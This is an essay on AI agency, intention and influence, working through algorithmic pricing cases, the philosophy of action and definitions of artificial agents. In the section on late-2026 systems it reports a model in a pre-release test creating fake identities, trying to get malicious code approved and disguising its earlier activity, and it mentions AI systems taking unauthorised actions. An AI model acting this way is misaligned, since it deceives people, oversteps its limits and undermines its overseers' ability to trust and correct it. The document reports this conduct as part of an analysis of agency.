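# Agency and intention in AI systems: can systems without goals have consequential influence?

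## What the question asks

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act. Since the 1950s, most philosophers of action have explained that capacity through intention. On their account, a being acts when it does something on purpose, and what it does by accident counts as its own action only because it results from something it did on purpose. This account is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which set prices, recommend videos, help banks decide on loans and carry out long tasks on the internet, because philosophers disagree about whether any of them intends anything. This raises three questions that people often confuse. Can a system that has no goals have large and systematic effects? Can those effects be attributed to the system? Does explaining or governing them require an intention somewhere?

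### Two booksellers

A case from 2011 is small enough to take apart completely. A researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, and found two new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the listings and worked out what was happening, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has archived. Once a day a seller named profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiply the two numbers and you get about 1.268, so every full round raised both prices by roughly 27%, which doubles them every three days. They peaked on 18 April. The next day somebody had evidently noticed: profnath's price fell to $106.23, and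 bordeebook's followed to $134.97. (At 27% a day, the climb from $135 to $23.7 million takes about 51 days.)

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Profnath probably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. Bordeebook probably did not have it and would have had to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it listed the book at a markup that would cover the purchase. Both strategies are sensible enough, and neither seller can have planned a price of $23 million. The programs certainly didn't plan it either, since each one, as far as Eisen could reconstruct them, multiplied a number by a constant.

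The two programs plainly influenced the listed prices, since without them the book would have cost something like the hundred-odd dollars it cost after the reset. It is less clear whether that influence had any consequence, because the same page offered fifteen used copies from $35.54 and nobody had to pay the inflated price. More is at stake in the petrol market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarised a study of German filling stations, many of which seem to have adopted self-adjusting pricing software around 2017. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted such software than the comparison with markets of non-adopters would predict. The full study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found a rise only where all the stations had adopted it. The economists had no direct evidence of anticompetitive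 behaviour by the firms.

Even in the book's case, it is harder to say whose influence it was. Removing either program would have stopped the climb, so each was necessary and neither was sufficient. You also can't find the spiral by inspecting one seller's rule. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, profnath's same rule would have helped to pull the price slowly down. People and firms contributed too. The sellers picked the constants and set no ceiling, a company may have sold them the pricing tool, and Amazon's site displayed each seller's price to the other. Identifying all these causes does not settle who should answer for the result.

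Intentions explain only part of what happened. Arithmetic is enough to explain why the price climbed, but to explain why one multiplier was 1.27, Eisen had to consider what a bookseller might want. Those intentions belonged to people, and they were aimed at something other than the outcome. The same difficulty arises in regulating such cases. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities have mostly looked for explicit communication between rivals. Under most countries' statutes, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no rule, even if customers end up paying more.

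A yes to the question about influence therefore leaves the other two open, and the answers to those two can also differ from each other. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. We can readily attribute the loss of water to the rock without supposing that it intended anything. A sleepwalker who injures someone has caused the injury, but *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) notes that judges do not treat such a case as they treat a premeditated crime. A trader may intend to move a market and fail to do so.

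### Agency, intention, goal, influence, attribution

How "agency" is defined can settle the debate in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense, in which anything that enters into causal relations acts on other things, from a narrower and more usual sense, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions. The rock in the pipe is an agent in the broad sense, while a system without intentions cannot be one in the narrow sense, whatever it does. The neutral definition of agency is the capacity to act, which leaves open what the parties disagree about, namely what acting requires beyond causing things.

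Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what agency is. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reported on a symposium of both groups held that May. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed separating three kinds of agency instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those and revise them. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree that engineers can measure by signs such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world. Xabier Barandiaran would reserve the word for things, such as living organisms, that maintain themselves and to which outcomes matter, and he described current AI as "intelligence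 without agency".

An intention is a state that commits its holder to bringing something about and guides what the holder then does. Some philosophers reduce it to a desire and a belief about how to satisfy that desire. Many others, following Michael Bratman, think this leaves out the commitment. Someone may want to see Rome and believe that a train goes there, but not intend to go. Once she intends to go, she looks up the timetable, turns down an invitation for the same weekend and buys a ticket.

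A goal is less demanding. It is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not the system has a mind. "Directed" has to mean more than "regularly ends up there", or the rock would have the goal of blocking the pipe. Kenton and colleagues propose that the difference lies in how the system would behave if the world worked differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay where it is if the pipe were wider.

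Influence is the difference a system makes to a decision, a price or a belief, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is hard because nobody can observe that alternative, so the German study had to use stations that had apparently not adopted the software as a substitute. Influence in this sense may be directed at its result or be a side effect of something else.

Attribution means crediting an outcome to a particular system, person or organisation. The word covers two judgements, one about what caused the outcome and one about who answers for it, and these may well differ. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) discusses security incidents disclosed by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, in which their systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions. It was clear which systems had acted, but Fourie observes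 that nobody had ascribed the actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

### Three meanings of "without goals"

The phrase "a system without goals" is ambiguous, and people often switch between its meanings when they argue about it. Four examples help distinguish these meanings: a random bidder, a forecaster, a learning price-setter and a language-model agent.

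In the strictest sense, a system without goals has no objective, so nothing in it ranks one outcome above another. The random bidder, a trading program, is an example. It draws a bid at random from the amounts its budget allows, submits it, and draws again. It keeps no record of whether it bought cheaply, and a run of terrible trades doesn't change how it bids. The booksellers' programs were similar, but used a fixed multiplication instead of a random draw. Such programs can still have influence, because a random bid that is high enough buys the goods and sets the price.

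In a looser sense, the system has an objective supplied by its training, but that objective takes no account of the system's own effects on the world. The forecaster is such a system. Its makers adjust it to fit past data as closely as possible, and the adjustment doesn't take into account how people later respond to its predictions. But people do act on predictions, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts an empty road, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, and neither result requires an objective that refers to viewers' tastes or to congestion.

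A system can predict its effects and still have no preference among them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on this distinction. The predictor could forecast what will happen after people read its answers, but it must not choose an answer for the sake of what will happen. Training is meant to ensure this. It would depend only on a fixed body of data and on prior assumptions, so that no answer gains an advantage from its results in the world.

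The learning price-setter is harder to classify. It adjusts a price according to the profit it earns, typically by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes actions more frequent when they earn more reward. Suppose a filling station's program can charge €1.70 or €1.75. It tries both and keeps a running average of the profit that followed each. It then mostly charges the price with the better average, but occasionally charges the other to keep the averages up to date. If the program also receives a rival's latest price, it can keep separate averages for each price the rival might charge. It may then develop a pattern of responses to the rival that no programmer wrote down.

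So the program responds to one of its own effects, the profit its prices bring in, and in that respect it looks much more like something that pursues a goal. Its objective doesn't include higher prices across the market, the effect that worries competition authorities, so with respect to that effect it is like the forecaster. It also matters whether the program is still learning. Kenton and colleagues would count a reinforcement-learning process as an agent, because it would arrive at different behaviour in a different world, but generally not the finished program once its developers have frozen it.

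On the third meaning, the system shows goal-like behaviour and lacks only the mental state of intention. This is the relevant meaning for language-model agents, which are language models that plan and take actions with software tools. *Agency in Humans and AI* by Chai and Railton (2025) says that people still mostly specify the end goals of current agents, while the systems form their own sub-goals and plans. One can accept this description and still deny that there is any intention behind the behaviour. At the May 2026 symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, however much their behaviour resembles that of agents.

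### The systems of late 2026

The two stronger claims, that a system has no objective or that it disregards the effects of its actions, are no longer very plausible for language-model agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, points out that they already plan and host live events without human help, making many decisions along the way that no user thought of. Fourie retells a more disturbing example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 before release. While pursuing a cybersecurity task, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code, and, after being challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This behaviour is hard to describe without the word "goal" but much easier to describe without "intention", and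 whether such systems act with intention is still disputed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and difficult to interpret without proper controls.

Many other systems have changed less. Forecasters, models that score applicants, and pricing programs are still in wide use, and they have either no objective or one that takes no account of their own effects. The reservation about price-setters that learn still applies. Chai and Railton remark that people do not usually regard systems that only predict or classify as agents. But calling a system a predictor does not guarantee that it lacks agency. Bengio and colleagues worry about what they call implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. A model that learns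 to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, and further training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters favours answers that steer people. A chatbot that its makers describe as a mere predictor may have had both kinds of training.

### Four views

Four views of agency compete over these cases.

- Only beings with intentions act, and since people set an AI system's purposes from outside, its results go back to design decisions, chance and error, as *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) maintains.
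- Acting requires neither intention nor understanding, so that AI can be, in the title phrase of Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, agency without intelligence.
- Goals are patterns that behaviour can show, and a system is an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts well what it does, an approach that List takes over, with amendments, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
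- Influence comes from a system's position and from the process that shaped it, so that a platform on which millions of people rely may steer them through its predictions whether or not anything in it qualifies as an agent.

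## Only beings with intentions act

Volcanoes destroy villages and detergent cleans stains, but nobody thinks that either of them acts. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* reports that some sceptics treat all talk of AI systems "doing things" in the same way, as a mere manner of speaking. The most influential work in the philosophy of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, supports their view.

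### Spilling the coffee

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A man asked why he is sawing a plank may say that he is building a shelf, which gives a reason. A woman asked why she knocked a cup off the table may say that she thought she saw a face at the window and jumped, which explains what happened but mentions only a cause. The question that asks for a reason does not apply if the honest answer is "I was not aware I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes comes as one falls asleep.

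For Anscombe, a single action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her best-known example, a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, and the people in the house are leaders of a murderous regime. If he wants them dead, he moves his arm in order to pump, pumps in order to refill the cistern, and refills it in order to poison the household. He is also clicking out a rhythm with the pump, but if you asked him why, he would say he hadn't noticed. His one action is therefore intentional when described as poisoning the household, but not when described as clicking out a rhythm. Anscombe also considered a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her test he doesn't poison anyone intentionally, though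 she went on to ask whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of work from the 1960s and 1970s, turned the point about descriptions into a test of what counts as an action. He argued that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. A man who means to spill his coffee does so intentionally. A man who means to spill his tea, but is wrong about what is in the cup, does not spill his coffee intentionally. Spilling it is still his action, because he intentionally empties the cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are the same event. If somebody jiggles his hand, the spill is not his action. Similarly, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. Mistakes are actions for the same reason. Nobody can miscalculate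 a sum on purpose, but to miscalculate is to calculate, which people do on purpose.

The claim that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description is the core of the standard theory of action. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this core the "standard conception" and keeps "standard theory" for a causal version, on which the right mental states must also cause the event in the right way. Davidson held the causal version and Anscombe did not.)

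The implications for machines depend on one more step in Davidson's account. People do many things by causing something else to happen. If someone kills a person by poisoning a grapefruit, the death counts as the poisoner's doing because the poisoner's act caused it. Such a chain of acts must start somewhere, so some acts must be primitive, meaning that the person doesn't perform them by performing another act that causes them. Davidson thought that these were bodily movements, in a broad sense that includes standing still and perhaps deciding. Agency extends through causation from a primitive act to its consequences, but only if there is such an act at the start.

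Now suppose the random bidder buys every lot in an auction and doubles the going price. The program did not do this intentionally under any description, because nothing in it ranks one outcome above another. So the purchase is not the program's action, and the program has no primitive act that would make the doubled price its doing. It caused the price to double without acting. The trader who started the program did act intentionally, and the doubled price is a consequence of that act.

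The view is strong because its defenders can accept every finding about the size of a program's effects and still explain those effects without an artificial agent. An unintended result can still be somebody's doing. The owner of bordeebook never meant to ask $23 million for a book about flies, just as the officer never meant to sink the *Bismarck*, but he did mean to list the book at a markup, and that led to the absurd price. The theory explains this with the same few ideas that explain the coffee example, and it rules out the excuse that the machine did it.

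Davidson's coffee test settles less about language-model agents. Wong separates two questions that philosophers of action have mostly treated as one: which of a thing's movements are its actions, and whether the thing can act at all. Davidson's coffee drinkers are healthy adults, so the second question doesn't arise. With an artificial system, we have to establish whether it can act before we can ask which of its movements are actions. The coffee test can't establish this, because using it requires already knowing who is capable of intending.

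Anscombe's question looks more promising, since a language-model agent will readily produce an answer when asked why it did something. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, call such answers simulations of reason-giving. People learn to give reasons among others who can understand and contest them, and on their view a system without consciousness can't take part in that. Even someone who rejects this premise about consciousness could doubt the answers, because Anscombe required that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves, and a program could produce a plausible reason by reading its own log, as a stranger might. Davidson's position is more awkward for the sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought that only human agents have the relevant mental attitudes, because having them requires competence in a language. That requirement excludes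 dogs, but whether it excludes a system that converses fluently depends on what competence involves, which is part of the dispute.

### Intention as commitment

Davidson at first reduced intention to desire and belief. He later admitted that he had underestimated cases like that of a person who intends to build a squirrel house but has not yet done anything about it, and perhaps never will. Michael Bratman built his account around such forward-looking intentions. In his view, they are partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out, and this commitment limits what the person later deliberates about.

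Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lectures for software designers, list the functions of such an intention. A traveller who has decided to go to Rome has to work out how to get there. She can rule out plans that conflict with the trip, rather than weigh Rome against every new invitation. She also keeps track of whether she is succeeding, so if the railway cancels her train, she looks for a bus. Somebody with limited time and knowledge could hardly get through a complicated week without such intentions.

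The same holds for a program with limited computing power, which is one reason why designers took the idea up. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, offered principles meant both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Their building block is the persistent goal. An agent has one if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it after believing that one is about to do it. The clause about belief keeps out things done by accident. A delivery robot built on this pattern would keep trying to deliver its parcel until it registered the parcel as delivered or the address as unreachable. (A weaker form of commitment lets the agent give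 up under other specified conditions as well, for instance if the customer cancels.)

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, followed Bratman more closely. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and they refused to define the last in terms of the other two. Their model represents an agent's state by sets of possible worlds, each of them a tree of branching futures:

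- the agent *believes* p if p is true in every world that it takes to be possible;
- it *has the goal* p if p is true in every world that it has chosen to aim for;
- it *intends* p if p is true in every world that it has committed itself to trying to bring about.

For each world the agent thinks possible, there must be a goal world that keeps only some of its branches, and for each goal world there must be an intention world cut down in the same way. This stops the agent from intending what it believes it cannot achieve. There can also be extra goal worlds that match none of the worlds the agent thinks possible. Rao and Georgeff use these extra worlds to model a visit to the dentist. The agent believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. All its goal worlds include the filling, but in one of the extra worlds the filling is painless. Because pain does not occur in every goal world, the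 agent neither has pain as a goal nor intends it, although it fully expects it. This is a formal version of Anscombe's distinction between the man who pumps in order to poison and the man who is only doing his job.

The logic can't show that a program storing a plan of this kind has an intention, because "believes" and "intends" are labels for sets of worlds, and the theorems would be the same under other labels. According to the programme from IVADO (2026), a panel at the May 2026 symposium was still discussing whether philosophers' concepts of intentionality and acting for reasons translate to BDI systems or language-model agents at all.

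Whether a program's stored plan counts as an intention depends largely on how the program uses it. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper round the store. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine, the shopper made a mistake in shopping and the detective made one in recording. The forecaster's output resembles the detective's list, since a mismatch with events shows that the forecast was wrong. A language-model agent's file of next steps resembles the shopper's list only if a mismatch leads the agent to change what it does and not just the file. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that even a durable intention may lie dormant, or the agent may postpone or revise it, so storing an intention doesn't determine when the agent will act on it. He also notes that a language model can reason fluently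 without keeping lasting commitments.

We can test whether a system has states that play Bratman's roles by checking whether its plan rules out conflicting tasks and whether it tries another route after a failure. A well-built BDI program may pass these tests by design, and some language-model agents seem to pass them for the length of a task. If intention is whatever plays Bratman's roles, then such programs have intentions, perhaps rather thin ones, and the standard theory implies that they act. Anyone who wants to deny this has to add a requirement. One option is to require internal states that really represent something, as most defenders of the standard theory do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Another is to require that the goals be the system's own.

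### Whose goals?

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* develops the point about ownership. Her main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. The program may have learned to recognise those signs without anyone listing them, and it may set its own sub-goals. But its caution makes sense only given the designers' aim of getting people to seek help. Organisms are different, Popa argues, because biology accounts for their goals of surviving and reproducing. Even if engineers built artificial creatures that reproduced, the creatures would do so because somebody found it cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

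Popa grants AI systems a minimal agency that requires no mental states, but denies them moral responsibility, which stays with designers, the institutions that approve a system and others who use it. This position is sensible, because the fact that a system's goals come from people doesn't show that it never acts. An employee who spends the day on a target set by her employer is still acting. Popa would reply that people, unlike machines, can also set their own goals. That difference matters a good deal in deciding who should answer for a result, but it doesn't show that pursuing someone else's goal isn't acting. Wong similarly argues that an artificial agent can act even if its agency is parasitic on human agency.

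*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* goes further and denies that current systems have agency in any meaningful sense. It argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems, by contrast, receive their purposes from outside and run deterministically. Where their output varies, as a chatbot's does, the article attributes the variation to design, because developers built in the random parameters that cause it. Makers also correct a system that fails to serve its purpose, as they would a tool. According to the article, calling such a system an agent draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy it.

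The last point is a fair warning whether or not AI systems have agency. The argument from randomness is weaker. The random bidder's maker chose to have the program bid at random, but didn't choose the bid of 37 that won the auction. If that bid counts as a design decision, so does everything else the program could have done. The article also assumes that internal representations are absent, which someone who thinks language-model agents have intentions would dispute.

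### Habits, wayward causes and results nobody wanted

Much human action seems to happen without intentions. An experienced driver changes gear while talking, and a jazz musician responds to a phrase before she could have thought about it. Critics of the standard theory argue that explaining such actions through mental states would require an absurd number of highly specific ones, and that trained dispositions triggered by the situation explain them better. If they are right, people often act without the intentions that the theory says action requires.

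Defenders answer that the theory never required conscious deliberation. Davidson required only that the person have attitudes from which she *could* have reasoned to the action, given the time. The driver's hand movements also serve a journey that she does intend. Anscombe had already accepted "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to her question, but insisted that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no intentional action. Habits therefore depend on a background of reasons. This reply seems good enough for human beings. It also excludes the random bidder, whose bids serve no larger project. But it makes the link between an action and its intention much looser, which helps the case for the language-model agent. If a gear change counts as action because it serves an intended journey, a routine call to a software tool might count because it serves a stored plan. That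 again leaves open whether the plan is an intention.

Davidson himself found the flaw in the causal version of the theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement that they would have justified, but he didn't let go intentionally, and he may not have acted at all. David Armstrong had proposed that the causal chain must follow the steps of the person's practical reasoning. This explains why a gunman doesn't kill intentionally if his shot misses the victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the man to death, since the stampede wasn't part of his plan. It doesn't explain the climber's case, where the chain goes wrong inside his head. Davidson despaired of spelling out the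 right way for attitudes to cause an action.

A common repair is to require that the intention keep guiding the movement until it is finished, which a fit of nerves does not do. Anscombe's account avoids the problem because it doesn't define intentional action by its causes. If asked why he let go, the climber can only answer as the woman with the cup did, that something startled him. So the difficulty doesn't refute the view that only beings with intentions act, but it does make the view harder to apply to machines. For example, an agent's plan might include the line "delete the old backups", and the plan file might grow so large that it fills the disk, causing the operating system to delete the old backups to make room. The plan would have caused the result it specified, but the agent wouldn't have carried it out. To show that a system acted on its plan, engineers have to trace how the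 plan led to the result, not just show that the two match.

Results that nobody in the chain intended are the most serious problem for this view. Defenders can cite the coffee example, and Popa sorts the cases by asking what a machine is for and which other norms it should respect. A Mars rover that has learned its own way of exploring and falls into a hole has failed at its goal, so the engineers should improve the design. A toy robot that learns to race round the flat and injures a child may have met its goal of entertaining, but it has broken a safety norm that its makers should have built in. *AI Narrative Breakdown* discusses the 2012 trading crashes more briefly, describing them as complex randomness or error.

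The higher margins at the German filling stations don't fit this scheme well. As far as anyone has shown, no firm designed that result. But it is odd to call it an error, because a program built to earn profit was earning more of it, and no owner would have wanted that fixed. The case can fit Popa's scheme if we count competitive prices among the norms that a machine should not undermine. We could then judge the outcome and look to the people who chose the software, but that wouldn't explain why the margins went up.

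Human intentions explain only part of this behaviour. They explain why a station has a price-setting program that learns and why the program tracks profit. If the program has learned to hold its price at €1.75 for as long as the rival does, and to cut it when the rival cuts, that pattern comes from the profits it recorded, and nobody chose it. Popa concedes that the causal chain in such systems is long and not fully intelligible. A defender of the standard theory can still insist that the program merely causes things, as detergent does. But the program, unlike detergent, changes how it works according to what a competitor did yesterday, and a theory that puts both under "causes a great deal but does nothing" has no term for that difference.

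## Acting without intention or understanding

A pricing program that changes how it works after watching a competitor calls for a description that doesn't also fit detergent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offered one that leaves minds out altogether. They start from a bare notion of an agent as a system that brings about a change in its environment. In this sense a man called Jan and an earthquake are both agents, so the two philosophers conclude that the notion leaves out too much, and they add three conditions:

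- *interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other;
- *autonomy*: the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside;
- *adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An earthquake fails the third condition, adaptability, because shaking a town does not change the rules that govern how the ground moves. A hospital thermostat that adjusts the heating to the room and the patients is interactive, but not autonomous or adaptive.

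The conditions do not include belief, desire or intention. Floridi and Sanders leave these out because nobody can look into another's mind, so they think we should assess agents, including humans, by what we can observe. This argument is not decisive, since courts infer intentions from behaviour every day. Floridi and Sanders also leave out goals. They could easily have added goal-directed behaviour as a fourth condition, since programs can show it, but they wanted to cover organisations and groups whose members jointly produce good or harm.

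### A machine made of matchboxes

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, a chosen set of observable features. Their main example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, filled with coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. For each move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box that matches the board. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during that game. After a draw the operator doubles them, and after a win quadruples them. Menace stops losing after enough games.

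Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond to its opponent but sees no sign of learning. An observer of a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level Menace meets all three conditions and is an agent. A third observer opens the boxes and reads the instructions. The rule, "draw a bead from the matching box", stays fixed while the machine's state, the number of beads, changes. At this level Menace is therefore not adaptive, and so not an agent.

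We therefore can't say whether a system is an agent until we say what we are observing. The two philosophers deny that this choice is arbitrary, because some levels suit a purpose better than others. People who use commercial software usually can't inspect its code, so a level that hides the code is the right one for them. Awkwardly, this means a company could end its program's agency for its users by publishing the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the designer's view and argues that a program controlled by an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility. A defender can reply that human learning might also look like a change of state under fixed laws to a neuroscientist who could observe every synapse. That reply treats people and machines alike, but it makes agency depend on how much the observer knows.

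### The four systems, seen from outside and inside

The learning price-setter works like Menace, but stores averages instead of beads. It affects and reacts to what customers buy, occasionally tries the other price without prompting, and changes how it responds to a rival as it gains experience. A competitor who watches its prices for a month sees an agent, while a programmer who can read the averages sees a fixed rule. After the developers freeze it, it isn't adaptive at either level of observation.

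A frozen forecaster fails two conditions because it computes only when someone asks and its rule stays the same. If engineers retrain it every night, subscribers who see only the forecasts will notice it improving, partly on data that its earlier forecasts helped produce. Whether the forecaster adapts or its engineers adapt it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes such trained models as having limited autonomy because they can carry out tasks independently. But the paper uses "autonomy" to mean freedom from direct external control, which a frozen forecaster can have without ever changing state on its own.

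From its user's point of view, a language-model agent meets all three conditions because it reads what its tools return, moves to the next step without a new instruction, and changes its approach when something fails. But an engineer who can see the model's input text and its parameters, which were fixed in training, can see that the same calculation produces every word.

The random bidder always draws its bids in the same way, but if it has a fixed budget that purchases use up, its bids will tend to fall after each purchase. To an observer who sees the bids but not the balance, the program will seem to have learned caution. At that level it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, yet it is hard to believe that hiding the balance can make it an agent. We could answer that this is a bad level for studying a trading program, but then the choice of level would help decide what counts as an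 agent, which the three conditions were supposed to decide.

### Accountable but not to blame

Floridi and Sanders intended their definition of an agent for use in ethics, and they hold that an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They imagine watching two carers in a hospital, a human and a program. Both respond to patients, make decisions using past and new information, and revise procedures that have failed, but one kills a patient and the other cures one. They argue that if you cannot tell which carer is the program, you should accept that both are moral agents.

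The program does lack responsibility. In their terms, a system is *accountable* for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states, so that it can deserve praise or blame. They don't use "accountable" in its everyday sense of having to answer for something. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, so he is accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good deed even though the search is only a game to the dog. This distinction lets us treat the German filling stations' pricing programs as a source of the higher margins, if the software did raise them, without supposing that any program schemed.

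Accountability of this kind may be an empty label. The two philosophers propose monitoring and modifying a harmful program, disconnecting it, or deleting it, and they compare this to building higher banks along a river that floods. But a river is not an agent, and a plumber replaces a leaking valve without holding it accountable. If holding a program accountable means only doing what we already do with faulty equipment, calling it accountable adds little to calling it a cause. Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts "moral factors", which acknowledges their moral effects without making them moral agents. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz denies that algorithms can be accountable at all, mainly because they are not sentient and so lack moral understanding. She seems to mean accountability in the everyday sense of having to answer for something. If so, her conclusion conflicts less with that of the two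 philosophers than it appears to.

Calling the source of a problem an "accountable agent" is more useful when the source adapts. Replacing a faulty valve stops a leak. But if a pricing program has learned to charge €1.75 and its owner resets the price to €1.70, the program will probably raise it again, because €1.75 still earns more. The owner has to change what the program learns from. Knowing that the source adapts therefore helps people see where to intervene, although the term "adaptive cause" would convey this just as well.

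The grander label may also draw attention away from the companies behind a system, a risk described in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. Timaite and Castelle (2025), who regard agency as a status that arises from social interactions, add in *Agents Without Agency* that this may give companies a reason to promote the label. Separating accountability from responsibility doesn't justify shifting the blame away from companies, because a program can be the source of a harm while the firm that released it is to blame. But the two philosophers who make this separation do encourage such shifting a little when they dismiss as outdated the view that some human being can always be found accountable for what software does. They are right that teams, bought-in components and later maintenance make it difficult to find the people accountable, but this doesn't show that there are none.

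### Success without intelligence

The 2004 definition leaves open whether a program has a mind. In a 2023 editorial, Floridi wrote that language models don't think, reason or understand, and that their success shows that one can act successfully without intelligence. Human beings had previously dealt with animals and with what they took to be gods and spirits, and now they have to deal with agents they made themselves that have no intelligence. His contrast between these agents and a sea wave again makes learning the difference between an agent and a mere cause. A wave has effects but cannot learn to produce better ones, whereas ChatGPT's developers had used reinforcement learning to improve its answers.

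Floridi's evidence included mistakes that chatbots made in early 2023, such as failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so that evidence is out of date. The notice for a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, still describes AI as acting effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. That claim now depends on his other argument, that the models process the form of texts and not their meaning. Critics dispute whether this rules out understanding. If Floridi is wrong about understanding, the systems could still be agents, but not unintelligent ones. The 2004 position is safer because it doesn't depend on whether the systems understand.

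Van Lier argues in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that a chatbot and its user produce a text together. The user needs understanding to choose a good prompt, check the answer and correct it, so the agent is the pair, which does have intelligence. This is a good objection to describing the chatbots of 2023 as agents without intelligence, but it is weaker for a language-model agent that works through a long task while nobody checks the steps.

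Wong makes a more basic criticism, that the editorial is among the works that assume artificial systems can act, without addressing how that is possible. This is a fair criticism of the editorial, but the three conditions proposed in 2004 were at least an attempt to say what acting requires.

### A price-setter, a robot and a bacterium

Computer scientists already had undemanding definitions of agency. As Facal notes, AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. In a 1995 survey, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set out a "weak notion" of agency. It became standard in work on multi-agent systems, where several programs cooperate or compete. A software agent in this sense operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. Their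 stronger notion adds mental concepts such as belief and intention, which the BDI models try to capture.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde started from living things and in 2009 proposed three conditions for "minimal agency". The system must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual. It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings, rather than just being pushed about by them, which they call asymmetry. And it must regulate those interactions by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies because its membrane separates it from the water, it drives its own movement, and it dies if it doesn't find food.

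Take three systems and the definitions disagree about all of them.

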